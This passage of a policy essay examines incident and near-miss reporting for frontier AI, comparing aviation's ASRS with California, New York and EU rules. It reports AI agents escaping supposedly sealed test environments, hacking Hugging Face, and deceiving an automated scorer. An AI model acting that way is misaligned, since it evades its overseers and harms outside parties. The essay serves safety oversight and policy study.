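Pooling reports also makes a year without events more informative. By the rule of three, one developer that sees no events in a year can rule out only a rate above three a year. If ten developers see none, they can rule out an average rate above 0.3 a year per developer.

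These gains depend on companies reporting what they see. If only half of the events are reported, the chance of at least two reports in a year falls from 59% to 26%. The companies also have to be reasonably alike. If one careless company has all the events, the pooled rate will be much too high for the other nine.

Near misses add far more data. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If near misses in the example were 50 times as common as serious events, ten developers would have about 100 near misses a year in total.

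### How pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It chose the space agency NASA to run the system. NASA has no power over airlines or pilots, so pilots can report mistakes to it without admitting them to the FAA, which could suspend their licences.

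Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send in reports, and in return they get some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will generally not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported it within ten days, did not break the rule on purpose, and have no other violation on their FAA record from the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

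NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports and can phone a reporter for more detail. They then remove names and other identifying information, and send the part of the form with the reporter's name back to the reporter as proof of filing. When a report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly lit runway, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but can't order anyone to act. It also publishes a monthly bulletin and a searchable database.

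According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received more than two million reports and provided information that no other source had. This shows that people use the system and that analysts learn from it. It is much harder to show that ASRS has prevented accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The number of reports isn't good evidence of this, since it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots become more willing to report. A more direct check would be to follow each alert and record whether the recipient changed anything.

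There is better evidence that mandatory reporting of data breaches has an effect. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that required companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But breach laws work partly through the threat of punishment, which ASRS deliberately avoids, so the result is weak evidence about confidential reporting.

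Copying ASRS has also proved difficult. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute ASRS's success partly to the FAA's early work with the aviation industry, and doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI. AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. Their products can also cause harm in many industries, so hospitals, banks and schools may each know about different incidents.

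### Why people overlook near misses

A voluntary system depends on people recognising that they have had a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this by asking students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission whose decisions ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss that only luck kept from becoming a failure. Participants gave the manager credit for the luck, rating the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

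In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option, such as waiting out a dust storm or driving a Mars rover through it. Those who knew that earlier risks had turned out well were more likely to take the risk again. They felt the risk was less dangerous, even though the calculated risk had not necessarily fallen.

It can be reasonable to lower a risk estimate somewhat after a near miss. Suppose the chance that a storm wrecks the rover is either 10% or 40%, and both figures are equally likely, so the average risk is 25%. The rover is more likely to survive three storms if the true figure is 10%, so by Bayes' rule its survival lowers the average risk to about 17%. But if engineers already know that the figure is 40%, surviving three storms should not change their estimate. And if the rover came through with a cracked wheel, the damage is a warning. Dillon and Tinsley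 considered this kind of updating as an explanation and concluded that people lowered their sense of the risk more than the evidence justified.

An AI company that waits for staff to volunteer near misses will therefore miss many of them. It can catch more by deciding in advance which events count as near misses, whether or not anyone finds them alarming. For example, it could require staff to report any case in which an agent reaches the internet from a test environment that was meant to be sealed. Under such a rule, OpenAI's staff would have filed a report in late May 2026, when a team first saw this happen. If the report had gone to other developers, Anthropic might have searched its own records two months earlier.

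### What AI developers must report

Four sets of rules in the United States and the European Union now deal with incidents involving the most capable AI models or with high-risk uses of AI.

| Rule | Who receives reports | Deadline | Do near misses count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only one narrow kind | In force since January 2026 |
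| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably as in California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | No | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Only as background to a serious incident | In force since August 2025 |

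SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind, which is the closest to a near miss, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

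California's AI safety law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which may be the most informative AI safety incident so far. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack fell below the law's threshold. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Many of the agents did use deception, but they aimed it at the test's automatic scorer and rarely at people.

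New York's law resembles California's but sets a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* adds that the duty applies whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if they aren't certain. Developers can be fined up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Both laws define catastrophic risk the same way, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might escape New York's law too.

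In the EU, Article 73 requires providers of AI systems in high-risk uses, such as medical devices and hiring, to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Wei and Heim find this definition somewhat ambiguous. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but they have 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so the duty will have little practical effect for now.

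Article 55 matters more to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, because it covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which both companies have signed, sets deadlines: 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, although lawyers could argue about whether the duty extends to an unreleased model under test. Under the code, companies also update the AI Office every four weeks until they have resolved an incident. They include data on related near misses, but do not have to report a near miss that nobody connects with a serious incident.

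### What reports will and won't reveal

Almost none of this information has reached the public. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, but from 1 January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary every year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks these summaries, listed none in August 2026. The AI Office does not have to publish the reports it receives.

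A Californian report also needs to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That may be enough for an official deciding whether to respond to an emergency, but an engineer at another company would want to know how the model got out and which warnings the staff missed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report.

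California may soon widen its law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). An expert panel then recommended broadening reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). By late November, Newsom's administration had drafted a bill and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

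Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would have made little difference in 2026, because the deadline runs from the moment a company discovers an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its intrusion of January 2026, and the shorter deadline would have brought that report forward by less than two weeks. A duty to look for incidents would do more, and OpenAI has asked for one. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", such as a model getting past another organisation's security.

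A wider duty would also need clear wording. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited vague US rules on reporting defects by denying that defects existed or were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problems that regulators had raised. Similarly, some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. The term "loss of control" is at least as open to interpretation. If an agent sends one unauthorised query to an outside chatbot, a cautious company might report it, while a less cautious one might call it a configuration error.

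Overlapping reporting rules also cause problems. The United States has at least 45 federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 agencies, and Wei and Heim argue that this makes the data hard to combine. AI reporting rules seem to be multiplying too, since Illinois has also passed a law like California's. A developer could end up reporting one incident to three states and the EU, in different formats and by different deadlines, without telling other developers.

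Companies can tell each other about incidents and near misses directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the indicator found few details of how the companies use the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has used it to warn another.

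### Public collections and their counts

Without official data, researchers rely on public collections of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and editors review it before adding it. Most of the database's material is news articles, and several articles can cover the same incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to scan news from around the world and group articles about the same event. The software also separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

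Both collections depend on the press, so they can include a near miss only if somebody has made it public. Anthropic's January intrusion could not have appeared in either before the company disclosed it in September. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but was limited to tangible harms from deployed systems and didn't track near misses. The database's own definition of an incident, however, includes "near harm". Wei and Heim add that such collections often lack the details engineers need, and that most of the database's leading contributors come from civil society. They contrast the database with a US directory of dam failures, which receives records from federal programmes and dam engineers.

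A count from these collections is not a rate, because it has no denominator. It is roughly the product of three numbers:

count = uses × harms per use × share of harms that the press reports

An invented example shows how misleading the count can be:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Harms per million conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
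| Share that the press reports | 1% | 2% |
| Cases in the database | 10 | 40 |

If the number of conversations grows eightfold while the risk in each one halves, the incident count quadruples. Comparing companies by their incident counts can be similarly misleading, because the company with the most users and the most famous name will tend to have the most reported incidents.

Official figures can also leave out the number of runs needed to calculate a rate. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the company admitted to having "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". Eighty losses of control would be a rate of one in a thousand if there were 80,000 test runs, but one in a million if there were 80 million. The figure also depends on what the company and the state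 count as losing control. It does show that such events recur, and each is worth studying whatever the rate. If reporting laws also required developers to state how many runs or conversations they had searched, regulators could begin to estimate rates.

### The fear of lawsuits

California's suit against OpenAI gives companies a reason to disclose less. NPR reports that the state is seeking damages and drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures to accuse it of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If publishing incidents makes a company easier to sue, its lawyers will advise it not to publish them.

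Wei and Heim found that people in other industries commonly give fear of liability as a main reason for not reporting incidents. In one survey of health workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Some companies also keep fewer records when they expect the records to be used against them, which leaves less information for anyone to learn from.

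Wei and Heim propose separating learning from accountability, because one system can rarely do both well. An agency without power to punish could receive reports of near misses, and the law could prevent those reports from being used in court. Companies would still report serious harms to a regulator. The legal protection should cover only the report itself, so that a court could still demand the logs and messages the company used to write it. Otherwise, a company could keep its evidence from the courts by reporting everything.

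This arrangement may still be less attractive to an AI company than ASRS is to a pilot. ASRS protects a pilot's licence and keeps their name confidential. An AI company has far more money at stake, and because there are so few developers, a detailed report may identify the company even without naming it. Letting individual engineers report in confidence, as pilots do, might work better.

The suit also shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. According to California, the 80 losses of control are more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If that is right, a legal investigation revealed near misses that OpenAI had not made public.

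### Secrets and security

Companies may also worry about revealing trade secrets to competitors. Kolt and colleagues propose that details of how a company builds its models go only to government, while other developers and independent experts receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join.

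Developers can report many incidents without revealing confidential details. For example, a warning that agents escaped through a shared software service reveals almost nothing about how a model works. This is harder when the suspected cause lies in training, as with Anthropic's flawed environments, because an explanation that others could use might describe the company's training methods. A developer could then share only the type of flaw and the test that exposed it.

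Publishing an unrepaired weakness can also help attackers. Software companies usually delay publication until they have released a repair, but Wei and Heim point out that faults in AI models aren't always so easy to repair. They distinguish security weaknesses, which are risky to share, from safety hazards, which others need to know about to learn from them. The escapes of 2026 involved both. An agency that receives reports could warn the affected companies at once and publish a less detailed account later. SB 53 already allows only officials who need to know to see companies' reports on the internal use of their models.

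### Whether lessons transfer between models

The last objection is that AI models differ too much for one company to learn from another's incidents. Aircraft of the same type behave almost identically, whereas each developer trains its models in its own way and replaces them within months.

The objection is partly right. In Anthropic's replays, different Anthropic models responded to different warnings, so a competitor could not assume that a warning that worked for Anthropic would work on its own models. Attack rates will transfer even less well because they also depend on the tasks and instructions.

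Lessons about test conditions transfer between companies better than lessons about a particular model. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both involved models that were stuck on a task and test environments that were poorly sealed. NPR reports that Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places they should not have reached. Any developer can check whether its tests are solvable and its environments are closed, whatever model it uses. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are useful for a similar reason, since a confusing chart can mislead the crew of any aircraft.

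Analysts will need enough detail to tell these two kinds of lesson apart. Wei and Heim note that AI researchers have not yet agreed on how to classify or investigate incidents. Until they do, two companies could describe the same failure so differently that nobody would notice the match.
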